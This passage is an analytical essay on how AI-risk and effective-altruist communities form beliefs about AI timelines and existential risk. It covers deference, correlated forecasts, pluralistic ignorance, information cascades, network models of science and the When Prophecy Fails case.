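One event in March 2026 seems to have changed people's views more than eight weeks of debate had. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke at Harvard for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a physicist who teaches there, then put questions and counterarguments to Soares for about 35 minutes before the audience joined in. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Kestin and Soares, compares the answers that 89 attendees gave before and after.

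The average risk estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people moved up, six moved down and 54 stayed in the same band. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the arguments, nine moved up and none moved down. Among the ten who called themselves experts, two moved down and none moved up.

Because the study had no control group, Kestin and Soares can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of answering the same question twice, or of sitting in a room where everyone knows which answer the speaker hopes for, even if the voting is anonymous. They also didn't contact attendees again later, so we don't know how long the change lasted. A fairer test would randomly assign half of a willing audience to take the survey before the talk and the other half to take the same survey afterwards, and would also need a follow-up some months later.

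Before the event, people who had heard little about AI risk gave roughly the same estimates as people who had heard a great deal. Afterwards, those who had heard little gave the higher estimates. This audience therefore didn't show the pattern Field describes, in which people less familiar with the arguments are less concerned. But people who know little about AI risk and aren't worried about it rarely attend a talk with that title, so Field's pattern could still hold among AI researchers.

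### Why neither side moved

Lack of time is the least convincing explanation for why the two sides in the adversarial collaboration didn't converge. The sceptics spent the equivalent of two working weeks on one question, and by the end they could state the other side's case. A year of study might change their minds, but the Harvard audience's views shifted within about an hour, which suggests that time isn't the main obstacle. People without a settled view can be persuaded quickly, but Rosenberg and colleagues deliberately chose people who disagreed strongly, so a group with less settled opinions might have converged more.

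Different starting points explain a good deal of the disagreement. The median sceptic puts the risk at 0.1%, or odds of 1 to 999. A risk of 25% means odds of 1 to 3, which are 333 times higher, so moving that person to 25% would take evidence 333 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. If METR found the dangerous abilities, the median sceptic would go up to 1%, which treats the finding as about ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. A second, independent finding of the same strength would bring that person only to about 9%, and nothing in the eight weeks of conversation was nearly as informative as either finding.

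The two groups' starting points differed partly because they had different ideas of what counts as evidence. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning. The concerned group started from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived, and thought past rates of change were little guide to something as new as AI. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but disagreed about whether it is more extraordinary that AI would kill everyone or that people would go on living safely beside something much cleverer than themselves.

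Differing priors don't explain everything, because people can also learn from the fact that a capable person disagrees with them. Distrust seems to have mattered here. Rosenberg and colleagues asked what would happen if at least three of five well-known alignment researchers halved their risk estimates by 2030. The median concerned participant would drop from 25% to 6%, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered wouldn't change their estimate at all. The sceptics' best crux was whether superforecasters would become more worried. The two groups doubted each other's judgement on this subject but weren't hostile, since most people in each group were satisfied with the other group's part in the project.

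Weak arguments could also explain these results. Neither side could point to a past case similar enough to settle the question, and several sceptics said that a demonstration would change their minds where theory had not. A careful person who hears weak arguments should barely change their estimate, and both groups barely changed theirs. But if that is why, their estimates depend mostly on what they believed at the start, and neither 0.12% nor 20% deserves much confidence.

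*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that participants in the original tournament disagreed because they looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely on distant questions, where nobody would soon prove them wrong. As evidence, it reports that the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme long-run forecasts, but not short-run ones.

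That pattern alone is weak evidence of bias, because someone who sincerely expects the danger to arrive in 2060 has no reason to make extreme forecasts for 2025. Karger and colleagues' stronger evidence is that the same people overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts of AI risk. A person can check others' forecasts, unlike extinction, and can sincerely believe that AI is very dangerous without thinking that everyone else believes it too.

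## Deference and what members think others believe

Deference means adopting another person's belief, or moving towards it, because that person holds it. It is often sensible, since few people have time to study AI forecasting themselves, and a respected researcher's expectation of AGI by 2033 is some evidence even without the reasons behind it. But people who defer also answer surveys and repeat their numbers in conversation, and a number they have partly borrowed looks the same as one they worked out alone.

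### Two honest answers to one question

An independent impression is what a person would believe from the evidence and arguments alone, giving no weight to whether others agree. An all-things-considered view also takes others' agreement or disagreement into account. Suppose a student reads the arguments about AI risk and from those alone would put p(doom) at 60%. The student then learns that most people who have studied the subject for longer say 10%, and settles on 20%. The student's independent impression is 60% and their all-things-considered view is 20%, and they could honestly give either when asked.

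According to the EA Forum's entry *Independent impression*, the idea goes back to April 2008, when Rolf Nelson, a reader of Overcoming Bias, complained that there was no accepted term for the opinion people hold before factoring in what others think. Yudkowsky suggested "independent impression". Robin Hanson later wondered where to draw the line. If one person has just looked something up in an encyclopedia and another vaguely remembers doing so years ago, it isn't obvious which of them has an impression and which a borrowed belief. The philosophy paper *Six Roles for Inclination* uses "inclination" for a similar state, in which someone accepts that the experts are probably right but the opposite still seems true to them. It argues that such inclinations can make a group's inquiries more accurate.

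When some people publicly give their own impressions and others give answers already adjusted for what they have heard, anyone who combines the answers counts some evidence more than once. Suppose Priya, Tom and Lena study AI timelines separately. Priya announces a date first. Tom averages it with his own impression before answering, and Lena then averages both answers with her own impression. Lena has now counted Priya's evidence twice, once directly and once through Tom's answer.

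| | Independent impression | Reported date |
|---|---|---|
| Priya | 2030 | 2030 |
| Tom | 2050 | 2040 |
| Lena | 2070 | 2047 |

A newcomer who averages the three reported dates gets 2039, but the average of the three impressions is 2050. Priya's research gets two-thirds of the weight in the newcomer's estimate and Lena's gets a ninth, only because Priya spoke first. The three also seem to agree more than they do, because their reports span 17 years while their impressions span 40. Many members therefore recommend stating independent impressions in discussion and using all-things-considered views to make decisions.

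### Whom members say they defer to

In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (October 2022), Sam Clarke suspected that few of the people who quote an AI timeline have formed their own view, and that everything the community knows about timelines may come from about ten people. If so, members who keep hearing the same dates will think the question is more settled than it is. Clarke suggested that people without their own view say whom they are deferring to, instead of just saying "median 2040".

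One commenter tried to trace such a chain in 2018, when more than a dozen people said AI was about to reach a certain milestone. When asked why, they said smart people they trusted had told them. The commenter found a couple of those people, who had heard it from other smart people and from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. The prediction came true about a year later. The people who repeated it were right to believe it, but their agreement was little more evidence than Hassabis's word alone.

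Clarke's post linked to a survey that asked people whom they deferred to most, second-most and third-most on AI timelines. Ninety-one users of the EA Forum and LessWrong answered. *Deference on AI timelines* (2023) reports that the two most common answers were the respondents' own independent impressions and Ajeya Cotra, each at least twice as common as any other answer. Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy and had written a long report, known as "bio anchors", that used various biological comparisons to estimate how much computation AI developers would need and when they could afford it. Next came Daniel Kokotajlo, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky, each named about twice as often as anyone ranked below these four.

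Clarke and a colleague, McCaffary, also tried giving three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third, which changed the order slightly but not the overall picture. They then grouped sources whose views rested on similar assumptions, putting Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and the bio anchors report together. Someone who defers to both Cotra and Karnofsky may be getting much the same information twice. A commenter pointed out that Epoch AI had given less weight to Cotra and more to Metaculus and to Samotsvety, a team of forecasters, in its own comparison.

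The respondents were volunteers, and people with their own views may have been more likely to take part. Even in an anonymous survey, people may not want to admit to themselves that they have no independent view, so a commenter proposed retitling the results "Who do people claim to defer to?" One respondent later suspected that they had chosen "inside view" too eagerly, when they really had confusion, some disagreements with other people's methods, and beliefs picked up from those around them.

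People can also mistake a belief they took from someone else for one they reached independently. When someone says that AGI is ten years away and gives technical reasons, the listener may think the reasons persuaded them, even though they would have dismissed the same reasons from a stranger. The speaker has also chosen which reasons to mention. Respondents who named a less famous source may also have deferred to Cotra indirectly, by relying on someone who relied on her.

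Cotra's position shows how quickly such a chain can change. In 2020 her median for transformative AI was 2050. Participants in the 2025 discussion *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* point out that by "transformative AI" she meant software capable of speeding up world economic growth about tenfold, to 20% or 30% a year. She has since written that she defers heavily on timelines to engineers at METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, because they have much more hands-on experience with the latest AI, so anyone who still defers to Cotra is now partly deferring to those engineers.

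### What 91 opinions are worth

Statisticians have a way to calculate how much information is lost when sources overlap. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources carries as much information as some smaller number of independent ones. In the simplest case, everyone is equally accurate and every pair of people has errors with the same correlation, *r*. If each person's error has variance σ², the average of *n* estimates has an error variance of σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. The average of *m* independent estimates has an error variance of σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives

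*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

For 91 estimates with a correlation of 0.3, this is 91/28, or about 3.3.

| Correlation | 10 people | 91 people | 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 91 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

However many people answer, the equivalent number of independent answers can never exceed 1/*r*, where *r* is the correlation between their errors. At a correlation of 0.3, increasing the sample from 91 to 1,000 adds almost no information, and one more person whose errors were unrelated to everyone else's would add more than the extra 909 people. INSEAD Knowledge gives a similar figure for business forecasts, where ten similar experts may provide only as much information as two or three independent ones.

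If each person is typically wrong by ten years, the average of 91 independent estimates would typically be wrong by about one year. If their errors had a correlation of 0.3, the average would typically be wrong by about five and a half years. Correlation also makes estimates cluster, which looks like confidence. At a correlation of 0.8, people who are typically wrong by ten years would typically differ from their group's average by only about four and a half years.

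The correlation of 0.3 between people's errors is only an illustration, because nobody can measure errors in predicted AGI dates until AGI arrives. Deference is only one source of this correlation. People who never speak to each other can still pick up the same mistaken assumption from a paper, so collecting independent impressions would lower the correlation without removing it.

Knowing who copied whom can recover some of the lost information. Suppose 91 people each repeat one of ten independent, equally good forecasters. About a quarter repeat one forecaster, another quarter repeat a second, and the rest divide evenly among the other eight. A plain average of the 91 answers is then about as accurate as an average of 6.4 independent forecasts. Someone who knew the sources could average the ten forecasts directly and get the accuracy of all ten. This is a good practical reason for Clarke's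 request that people name their sources.

### What researchers think their colleagues expect

People can also defer to a consensus that doesn't exist. Pluralistic ignorance occurs when most members of a group misjudge what most other members think. AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, looked for it in 2024 with two surveys, one of about 250 effective altruists and one of about 125 alignment researchers (Berg, 2024, *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*).

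Respondents volunteered through posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum, and AE Studio gave $40 to charity for each one. The effective altruists were supposed to be spending more than five hours a week on a particular cause. About 80% of the alignment researchers had funding for their work and 18% helped to lead an organisation. But at least one respondent took part mainly to direct the $40 to a training programme that was short of money, and wasn't sure they counted as an alignment researcher.

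Respondents rated their agreement with statements of the form "I think X" on a five-step scale. Later they rated statements of the form "I think the community as a whole believes X". Berg compared the two sets of answers.

| Statement (group) | Own views | Predicted views |
|---|---|---|
| I expect AGI within five years (alignment) | most disagreed | mostly agree |
| Advancing AI capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive (alignment) | most disagreed | mostly agree |
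| Longtermist causes should be EA's primary focus (EA) | about 25% agreed, 45% disagreed | over 40% agree |
| AI and existential risk are promising causes (EA, average from 1 to 5) | 3.84 | 4.43 |

Effective altruists also overestimated, by a factor of about two and a half, how often others would name high intelligence as the quality that most makes a person effective. They underestimated how much others valued a strong work ethic and the ability to collaborate. Alignment researchers were wrong about some of their colleagues' views, but they correctly predicted which kinds of research their colleagues found most promising. Tests of AI systems and attempts to understand how those systems work internally ranked highest, and more theoretical work ranked lowest.

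The most worried forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament overestimated how much others shared their worry. The alignment researchers made the opposite mistake about AGI, thinking their colleagues' views were more dramatic than their own.

The AGI result doesn't show that alignment researchers thought AGI within five years was very unlikely, since a researcher who saw a 30% chance of it might well disagree with "I expect AGI". Comparing predicted with actual answers can also exaggerate a group's errors. If everyone knew that 60% of researchers agreed with a statement, they might all "somewhat agree" that the community believed it, and the predictions would look far more one-sided than the truth. But this can't explain why researchers predicted agreement where most of them disagreed.

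Other evidence suggests that the researchers' own answers were fairly typical. The 2024 survey's five-year window ended in 2029. Almost two years after the survey, only 22% of the leaders at the Summit on Existential Security saw an even chance of AGI by the end of 2030. They were a different group with their own definition of AGI, but it would be surprising if most alignment researchers in 2024 had expected AGI by 2029 and the field's leaders had then become so much more cautious.

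The most likely explanation for the mistake is that people who expect AGI very soon have more reason to write about it, and others have more reason to share what they write. Secrecy can cause the opposite mistake. A participant in the 2025 discussion recalled a private talk in 2018 at which two people close to Open Philanthropy took short timelines seriously but demanded confidentiality. They feared that openness would draw others into building AI without convincing them of the danger.

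Misjudging what colleagues believe matters more when people also defer to them. A researcher whose own reasoning points to AGI in 2036, but who wrongly believes that most colleagues expect it in 2028, might split the difference and tell people 2032. The next person to ask around will then hear dates earlier than anyone's own reasoning supports.

### The dispute over cause priorities

The most contested result concerned effective altruists' priorities. AE Studio found that its respondents considered global health and animal welfare more promising than AI risk, although they had predicted that the community would put AI risk first. David Moss of Rethink Priorities replied that this contradicted the EA Survey's much larger samples, which showed global poverty only marginally ahead of AI risk among all respondents, and animal welfare well behind both. Among the more than 500 respondents who worked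 for effective altruist organisations, AI risk and preventing pandemics ranked highest.

Berg answered that the two surveys had sampled different people, because AE Studio wanted only those actively involved in a cause. Moss pointed out that this made the conflict worse, since the EA Survey finds more support for work on AI among highly engaged members. Berg's better argument was that the questions differed. AE Studio asked how promising each cause was, so respondents could call all of them very promising, while the EA Survey asks how the community should divide its resources. Moss agreed that this might explain part of the difference, but thought "promising" was a poor measure of priorities because it can suggest something new and unproven.

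Berg and Moss also disagreed about longtermism. Berg had described effective altruists as lukewarm about it. In Moss's data, responses to a strongly worded longtermist statement clustered around agreement and disagreement, which suggests the community was more divided than indifferent. People might also favour longtermist causes but think that the movement shouldn't have a single focus, or that it had handled its shift towards those causes badly. Both accepted that a sizeable minority thought the movement had gone too far towards longtermism.

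Berg conceded that Rethink Priorities' results were a better guide to action because the sample was larger and the questions more precise. This also affects the finding about pluralistic ignorance, since respondents were predicting the views of the whole community, and Berg noted that their predictions resembled what Rethink Priorities had found in 2020. If the EA Survey is the better measure, AE Studio's respondents knew their community fairly well, and their predictions looked wrong only because they were compared with an unusual sample's answers to an unusual question. Priorities may have shifted somewhat since then. Moss has noted that members' support for animal welfare appears to have grown in recent years.

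### How far to defer

In *Deferring*, Cotton-Barratt (2022) distinguishes deferring to people because they probably know better from deferring because one is expected to, as an employee does with a manager. The first lets people use knowledge they don't have time to acquire, and the second helps groups coordinate. Neither requires believing that the other person is always right, so in practice people have to decide whom to defer to and how much.

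In April 2022 Yudkowsky published an essay suggesting that humanity was almost certain to die from misaligned AI and could only hope to "die with dignity". Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, noticed that the essay had upset many readers although it contained few new arguments, and took this as a sign that they were responding to the fact that Yudkowsky believed it. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), Garfinkel argued that people shouldn't give Yudkowsky's estimates more weight than those of anyone else who is smart and has thought about the subject for a long time.

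Garfinkel's case rested on Yudkowsky's record. In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky predicted that nanotechnology powerful enough to destroy humanity would arrive by 2010. In 2001 he thought a small team could build an AI that would surpass people, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with Hanson, he imagined a few programmers in a basement having a crucial insight that would make AI vastly more capable very quickly, without much computing power. Modern AI has instead needed enormous amounts of computing power and data. Garfinkel called his own examples cherry-picked and said that a fuller list would look better.

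In the discussion that followed, Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected that anyone who develops new ideas will have a mixed record, and that people with clean records have often avoided bold claims. Ngo also thought the method favoured people who report all-things-considered views, because borrowing from others makes them sound better calibrated. More people then defer to them, and original thinkers lose influence. Garfinkel replied that thinking originally and giving reliable probabilities are different skills, since the first person to take an idea seriously may have done so out of overconfidence and may be attached to it afterwards. But Garfinkel admitted that the post hadn't properly weighed Yudkowsky's record against his expertise, and that its main claim needed more support.

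Ngo and Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, then argued about whether exact probabilities matter. Shah gave the example of work to prevent pandemics that could end humanity. If AI has a 99.99% chance of killing everyone, that work helps in only one future in 10,000, but if the chance is below 50%, AI reduces the work's value by less than half. Ngo replied that nobody should adopt Yudkowsky's number outright, and that combining it with other views would make the difference much smaller.

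A simple calculation shows that both have a point. The table assumes that everyone else puts the risk at 10%, and shows how much of its value pandemic work keeps depending on the weight a funder gives Yudkowsky's estimate. It includes an estimate of 95% for Yudkowsky because one participant in the discussion guessed that this was closer to his all-things-considered view.

| Weight given to Yudkowsky | If Yudkowsky says 99.99% | If Yudkowsky says 95% |
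|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.01% | 5% |
| 50% | 45% | 47.5% |
| 30% | 63% | 64.5% |

A funder who defers completely to Yudkowsky needs to know exactly what he believes. Ngo argued that a funder who defers only partly hardly needs to know whether his estimate is 95% or 99.99%. Shah argued that the choice between 30% and 50% still makes a considerable difference to such a funder.

In *Making decisions using multiple worldviews*, Ngo (2022) recommends deferring to other worldviews' advice on what to do instead of to their probabilities. In comments on Philip Trammell's *Ingroup Deference*, Ngo gives the example of a plan that you think has a 90% chance of earning $1,000 and experts think has a 10% chance of earning $100. Averaging the two probabilities and the two sums separately gives a 50% chance of $550, worth $275. But the plan is worth $900 on your view and $10 on the experts', which averages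 $455. Averaging them separately leaves out the fact that if you are right about the chance, you are probably right about the money too. This is a good argument against borrowing beliefs one at a time, but not against all-things-considered views, because someone who gave each whole view a 50% chance of being correct would also get $455.

Trammell argues that whether effective altruists should trust each other more than outsiders depends on how the group formed its unusual beliefs. If members started with ordinary opinions and changed them after research that outsiders haven't done, the research is a reason to defer to them. If they held unusual opinions from the start, a member should move towards what outsiders think. Ngo objected that effective altruists have always been more open to ideas that sound like science fiction, and that events have often proved them right. Trammell replied that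 outsiders can see that record too, so members need some further reason to think outsiders have underrated it. He allows that years of close contact with a group might provide one.

Members can also defer too little. A commenter on Clarke's post described "anti-deference", in which people dismiss experts such as the psychologist Steven Pinker and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus because they doubt that AI is so dangerous or advancing so fast. People may also dismiss whole fields. Someone who gives 30% weight to Yudkowsky and none to cognitive science is still deferring, but only to someone within the community.

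### Which number to state

Some researchers publicly give an estimate that includes less deference than the one they hold. One AI safety researcher gave a 50% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within five years. The researcher said this was closer to their view before deferring to others, and that they gave it to avoid setting off a chain of people deferring to one another. After they took other people's opinions into account, their distribution was a bit wider and its median somewhat later. They said the two views were hard to separate completely, since talking to many people had shaped even the less deferential one.

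This makes public discussion more informative, as it would have for Priya, Tom and Lena, but only if listeners know about it. A funder who takes the researcher's stated number as a considered recommendation will plan for AI to arrive sooner than the researcher would. A survey that asks only for a median will get independent impressions from some people and all-things-considered views from others, so the spread of answers will partly reflect how many people gave each kind. Surveys could fix most of this by providing a separate box for each and asking respondents about their sources.

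It also isn't always clear whether people should act on their independent impression or their all-things-considered view. A commenter on *Independent impressions* argued that working from one's own impression can be more motivating, and advised against moving far towards other people's beliefs when their arguments aren't persuasive. Others may ignore a risk because they know of a good counterargument, or just because it isn't fashionable to worry about it. A community also benefits when its members pursue different ideas, some of which will turn out to be right. But the all-things-considered view is the natural one to use when deciding how much to save. If someone's pension contributions don't match their public timeline, that timeline may simply be their independent impression.

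## How these communities come to agree: sociological studies and models

A community can come to agree without its members deferring to one another if it hires and funds people who already share its views, if those who disagree leave, or if the same good evidence persuades everyone. Sociologists have described how AI safety researchers and effective altruists form their beliefs, and economists and philosophers have modelled how groups of sensible people can settle on a false belief.

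### How claims gain standing

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) treat the people who work on AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They analyse four of its activities: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. Their main claim is that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. They imagine a computer science student who joins a reading group, finds the forums, and chooses a career in AI safety. The student then takes a job at an AI company and reads safety papers that others post on the same forums.

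A claim can follow a similar path. Suppose a forum post argues that AI will soon automate AI research. Forecasters turn the idea into a question with a date, a funder cites their forecast when inviting applications, and a fellowship trains people to work on the problem. Those people write papers and post them on the forum. Jobs, funding and a body of papers now depend on the claim, even if nobody has checked the original argument since it was posted.

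Money can speed this up. Ahmed and colleagues describe how the Future Fund spread longtermist ideas in 2022 by paying for organisations, research and media. The cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried financed the fund through his exchange FTX. It dissolved when FTX went bankrupt that November, but the community carried on.

Some prize competitions, though, have rewarded disagreement with the funder. In September 2022 the Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would substantially change its own probabilities about AI. After the fund collapsed, Open Philanthropy ran a smaller contest on the same theme. One of its two first prizes went to an essay arguing that investors don't expect transformative AI soon, and the other went to an essay criticizing a well-known argument for catastrophe. The funder still chose the questions and the judges.

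The study's largest limitation is that it has no comparison group. Ahmed and colleagues deliberately exclude parallel communities, such as AI ethics researchers who focus on present harms. Particle physicists also recruit students, award prizes and depend on a few funders, so these practices alone don't show that AI safety researchers agree for worse reasons than other scientists do.

Public writing is also a biased record. In the discussion of *I want an ethnography of EA*, a member points out that people write up what is easy to justify or makes them look good, and play down what is opaque or unflattering. Another comment suggests that people might speak more freely to an ethnographer who kept them anonymous.

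Interviews avoid part of this problem. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interviewer asked 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024 how advanced AI might arrive, how it might cause a catastrophe, and what mistakes the AI safety community had made. The interviewer asked them to answer from their own model of the world instead of deferring to others. Their answers showed that the field was more divided than outsiders might think. Interviews with 17 chosen experts can't show how common each view is, but disagreement should be easier to find when people give independent impressions.

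### Value alignment and error correction

In 2020 Carla Zoe Cremer, drawing on five years' experience of effective altruism, argued that the movement's preference for "value-aligned" people was weakening its ability to notice mistakes. People who share goals and methods are likely to share blind spots too. But they also waste less time arguing, which is a sensible reason for a movement devoted to doing the most good per dollar to prefer them.

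Cremer thought several habits made this worse over time. Leaders moved between a few organisations and funded people who thought as they did. Members admired intelligence so much that someone puzzled by a leader's decision might keep quiet for fear of seeming slow. They welcomed minor criticism, which made everyone feel open-minded, but criticising basic assumptions could mark someone as an outsider. People who didn't fit in left or never joined. Some members told Cremer they shared these worries but hadn't voiced them in case they lost respect or funding.

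The argument's firmest numbers come from surveys of ethical views. Between 2014 and 2019, 64% to 81% of effective altruists surveyed favoured consequentialism, the view that only the consequences of actions matter morally, compared with 23% of professional philosophers. Cremer accepts that effective altruists might be right, and that the movement may attract consequentialists rather than make them. The second explanation seems likely, since a movement about measuring the good one does will appeal to people who already think that way. Shared ethics also doesn't imply shared forecasts, since two consequentialists can disagree by fifty years about when AGI will arrive.

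Whether "value alignment" does harm therefore depends on what people mean by it. A vaccine charity wouldn't hire someone who doubted that vaccines work, and Cremer agrees that a group can't keep reopening its most basic questions. *What actually is "value-alignment"?*, a later post by several members, argues that in practice the term means accepting a package of philosophical, political and methodological views, and rarely just a dedication to doing good. If so, employers are selecting for conclusions as well as goals, and their staff's agreement about AI is weaker evidence that they are right.

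*Effective Altruism Has Very Good Epistemics* takes the opposite view. The blogger who wrote it used to wonder whether ideas such as the priority of AI risk had spread through imitation, without anyone vetting them. After getting to know the movement's leaders, especially since joining the research organisation Forethought, the blogger grew more impressed by how they made decisions. Cremer would expect the people these organisations hire to admire their leaders. But insiders also know more about how the leaders reach decisions, and a theory that discounts every favourable insider would be impossible to refute.

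Open criticism from inside the movement continues. *My disagreements with CEA's approach to stewarding EA* (2026), by someone who had worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism for about six years, argues that the Centre's brand strategy promotes a positive story about the movement at the expense of an accurate one. The critic can evidently say this in public, though only after leaving the job. A stronger test of Cremer's argument would compare how quickly organisations with more and less uniform staff noticed similar mistakes. The FTX collapse is a poor test, because professional investors with no interest in effective altruism also missed the fraud.

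### Information cascades

An information cascade occurs when people sensibly ignore their own evidence because of what others have already chosen. Abhijit Banerjee published a model of this in 1992, as did Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch.

Suppose people take turns saying whether AGI will arrive before or after 2035. At the start, both answers are equally likely. Each person has one piece of private evidence, which points to the right answer two times in three. They hear the earlier answers but not the evidence behind them. If their own evidence exactly balances what they have heard, they go with their own evidence. In this example, the right answer is "after".

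| Speaker | Own evidence | Earlier answers | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | before | none | before |
| 2 | before | 1 before | before |
| 3 | after | 2 before | before |
| 4 | after | 3 before | before |
| 5 | after | 4 before | before |
| 6 | after | 5 before | before |

The third speaker can tell that the first two both had evidence for "before". Those two pieces of evidence outweigh the third speaker's one, so the third speaker says "before" too. The fourth speaker realises that the third would have said "before" whatever their evidence was, and so learns nothing from that answer. The fourth speaker and everyone afterwards are therefore in the same position as the third. All six give the wrong answer, even though four of them have evidence for the right one.

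The first two speakers both have correct evidence with probability 4/9 and both have misleading evidence with probability 1/9. Otherwise their answers cancel out and the next two speakers start again. A correct cascade is therefore four times as likely as a wrong one, so 20% of cascades are wrong however many people speak. If 101 people answered without hearing one another, the majority would be wrong less than one time in a thousand.

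Members of these communities habitually give probabilities, which should protect them. If asked for a credence in "before", the third speaker would say 67% if their own evidence favored "after" and 89% if it favored "before". Listeners could infer the speaker's evidence from the number, and the fourth speaker could use it. This works only if listeners know how the speaker arrived at the number, and members often mix independent impressions with deference to others without saying so.

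Career and grant decisions don't show how confident the people making them were. When an admired friend leaves a good job to work on AI safety, others see the decision but not that the friend was only 55% sure about it. Cascades are therefore more likely in members' actions than in their reported credences.

Chains of deference such as the one that led back to Demis Hassabis look like cascades, but it may be right to repeat a well-informed source. To better distinguish the two, organisers of introductory AI safety courses could randomly assign newcomers to discussion groups and record their views before and after. If the groups reached different consensuses depending on who spoke first, members would mostly be influencing each other. If every group moved to about the same view, the course reading would be the more likely cause, though it could still be one-sided, which is a different problem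 from a cascade.

### Why fewer connections can help

A cascade arises because people can't see each other's evidence, but sharing all the evidence can also lead a group to the wrong conclusion. In 2007 the philosopher Kevin Zollman published simulations in which scientists who saw only a few colleagues' results found the truth more often, but more slowly, than scientists who saw everyone's.

Suppose six researchers can choose between an old method that works half the time and a new one that works either 60% or 40% of the time. The true rate is 60%, but each researcher starts out 60% confident that the new method is better. In every round, each makes ten attempts with the method they currently prefer. Each success with the new method multiplies the odds that it is better by 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5.

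In the first round, researcher 1 is unlucky and succeeds only three times, while the others each succeed five times. If everyone sees every result, they see four more failures than successes, so all six end up only 23% confident in the new method and return to the old one. They never try the new method again, so they don't discover their mistake.

Suppose the researchers are instead arranged in a ring, where each sees only their own results and those of their two neighbors. Researchers 2 and 6 see the bad result and give up the new method, as does researcher 1. The other three don't see it and continue. Suppose everyone who uses the new method from then on succeeds six times out of ten. The table shows each researcher's confidence in the method.

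| After round | Researcher 1 | Researchers 2 and 6 | Researchers 3, 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 23% | 60% |
| 2 | 23% | 40% | 88% or more |
| 3 | 23% | 60% | 97% or more |
| 4 | 60% | 88% | over 99% |

Researchers 2 and 6 come back after the third round, and their results bring back researcher 1 after the fourth. The ring helps because some researchers go long enough without hearing about the unlucky results to gather more evidence.

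Zollman later used stomach ulcers as a historical example. In 1954 a study of more than a thousand patients found no bacteria in their stomachs, and most researchers abandoned the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s and won a Nobel Prize. But in 2017 Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor showed that sparse networks help mainly when the problem is hard, for example because there are few researchers or one method is only slightly better than the other. In easier cases, sharing everything works about as well and is faster.

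The best-known AI forecasters are closely connected. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Ryan Greenblatt gave that prediction about a 6% chance and thanked eight people for comments or discussion, including Ajeya Cotra, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. Kokotajlo had moved his own median to the end of 2029 in August 2025, just after a conversation with Greenblatt. According to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, a year later Kokotajlo chose a slower trend for one important input, partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt. These forecasters check one another's work, but an error one of them misses could easily spread to the rest.

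Zollman's model doesn't fit forecasts of when AGI will arrive very well, however, because new AI models come out whatever forecasters believe. It fits the choice of research directions better, since nobody learns whether a neglected way of making AI safe would have worked. Evidence for the effect would be an approach that most of the field dropped after a few poor results but an isolated group later made work.

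The model also partly supports the separation that critics complain about. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem, escaping academia's drawbacks but perhaps losing some of its strengths. That separation may have allowed a small group to keep studying the subject when most AI researchers dismissed it, but now that the group is large and influential, the separation mainly keeps out people who could correct it.

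### *When Prophecy Fails*

Believers' reactions to a failed forecast can also reveal why they believed it. The classic account is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, believed that aliens had warned her of a great flood on 21 December 1954 and would rescue her followers in flying saucers. The psychologists and several paid observers joined her group, posing as believers.

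No saucers came. Early that morning Martin announced a message that God had spared the world because the group had spread so much light. According to the book, most of the committed members became more convinced than ever and began to seek converts and publicity, which they had avoided before. Festinger explained this as a result of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with each other or with what they have done. People who had given up jobs for the prophecy could ease the discomfort by persuading others that it was true.

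*Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (Kelly, 2025) uses newly unsealed papers of Festinger's to argue that this account is false and that the psychologists knew it. The group had tried hard to recruit people before the flood date. *When Prophecy Fails* claims that no publication printed a warning by Charles Laughead, a leading follower, but Kelly found it in a magazine from September 1954. The book also describes two similar visits to Martin's house, but treats the one in early December as a sign of little recruitment and the one on 18 December, after the saucers had failed to arrive when first expected, as a sign of a great deal.

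The psychologists also influenced what they were observing. Martin's followers treated Riecken as a spiritual authority, and he played along. After the saucers failed to arrive, he openly doubted Martin's explanation and left the house, and Martin despaired. When he came back and declared that his doubts were gone, she cheered up and wrote the message about God's mercy.

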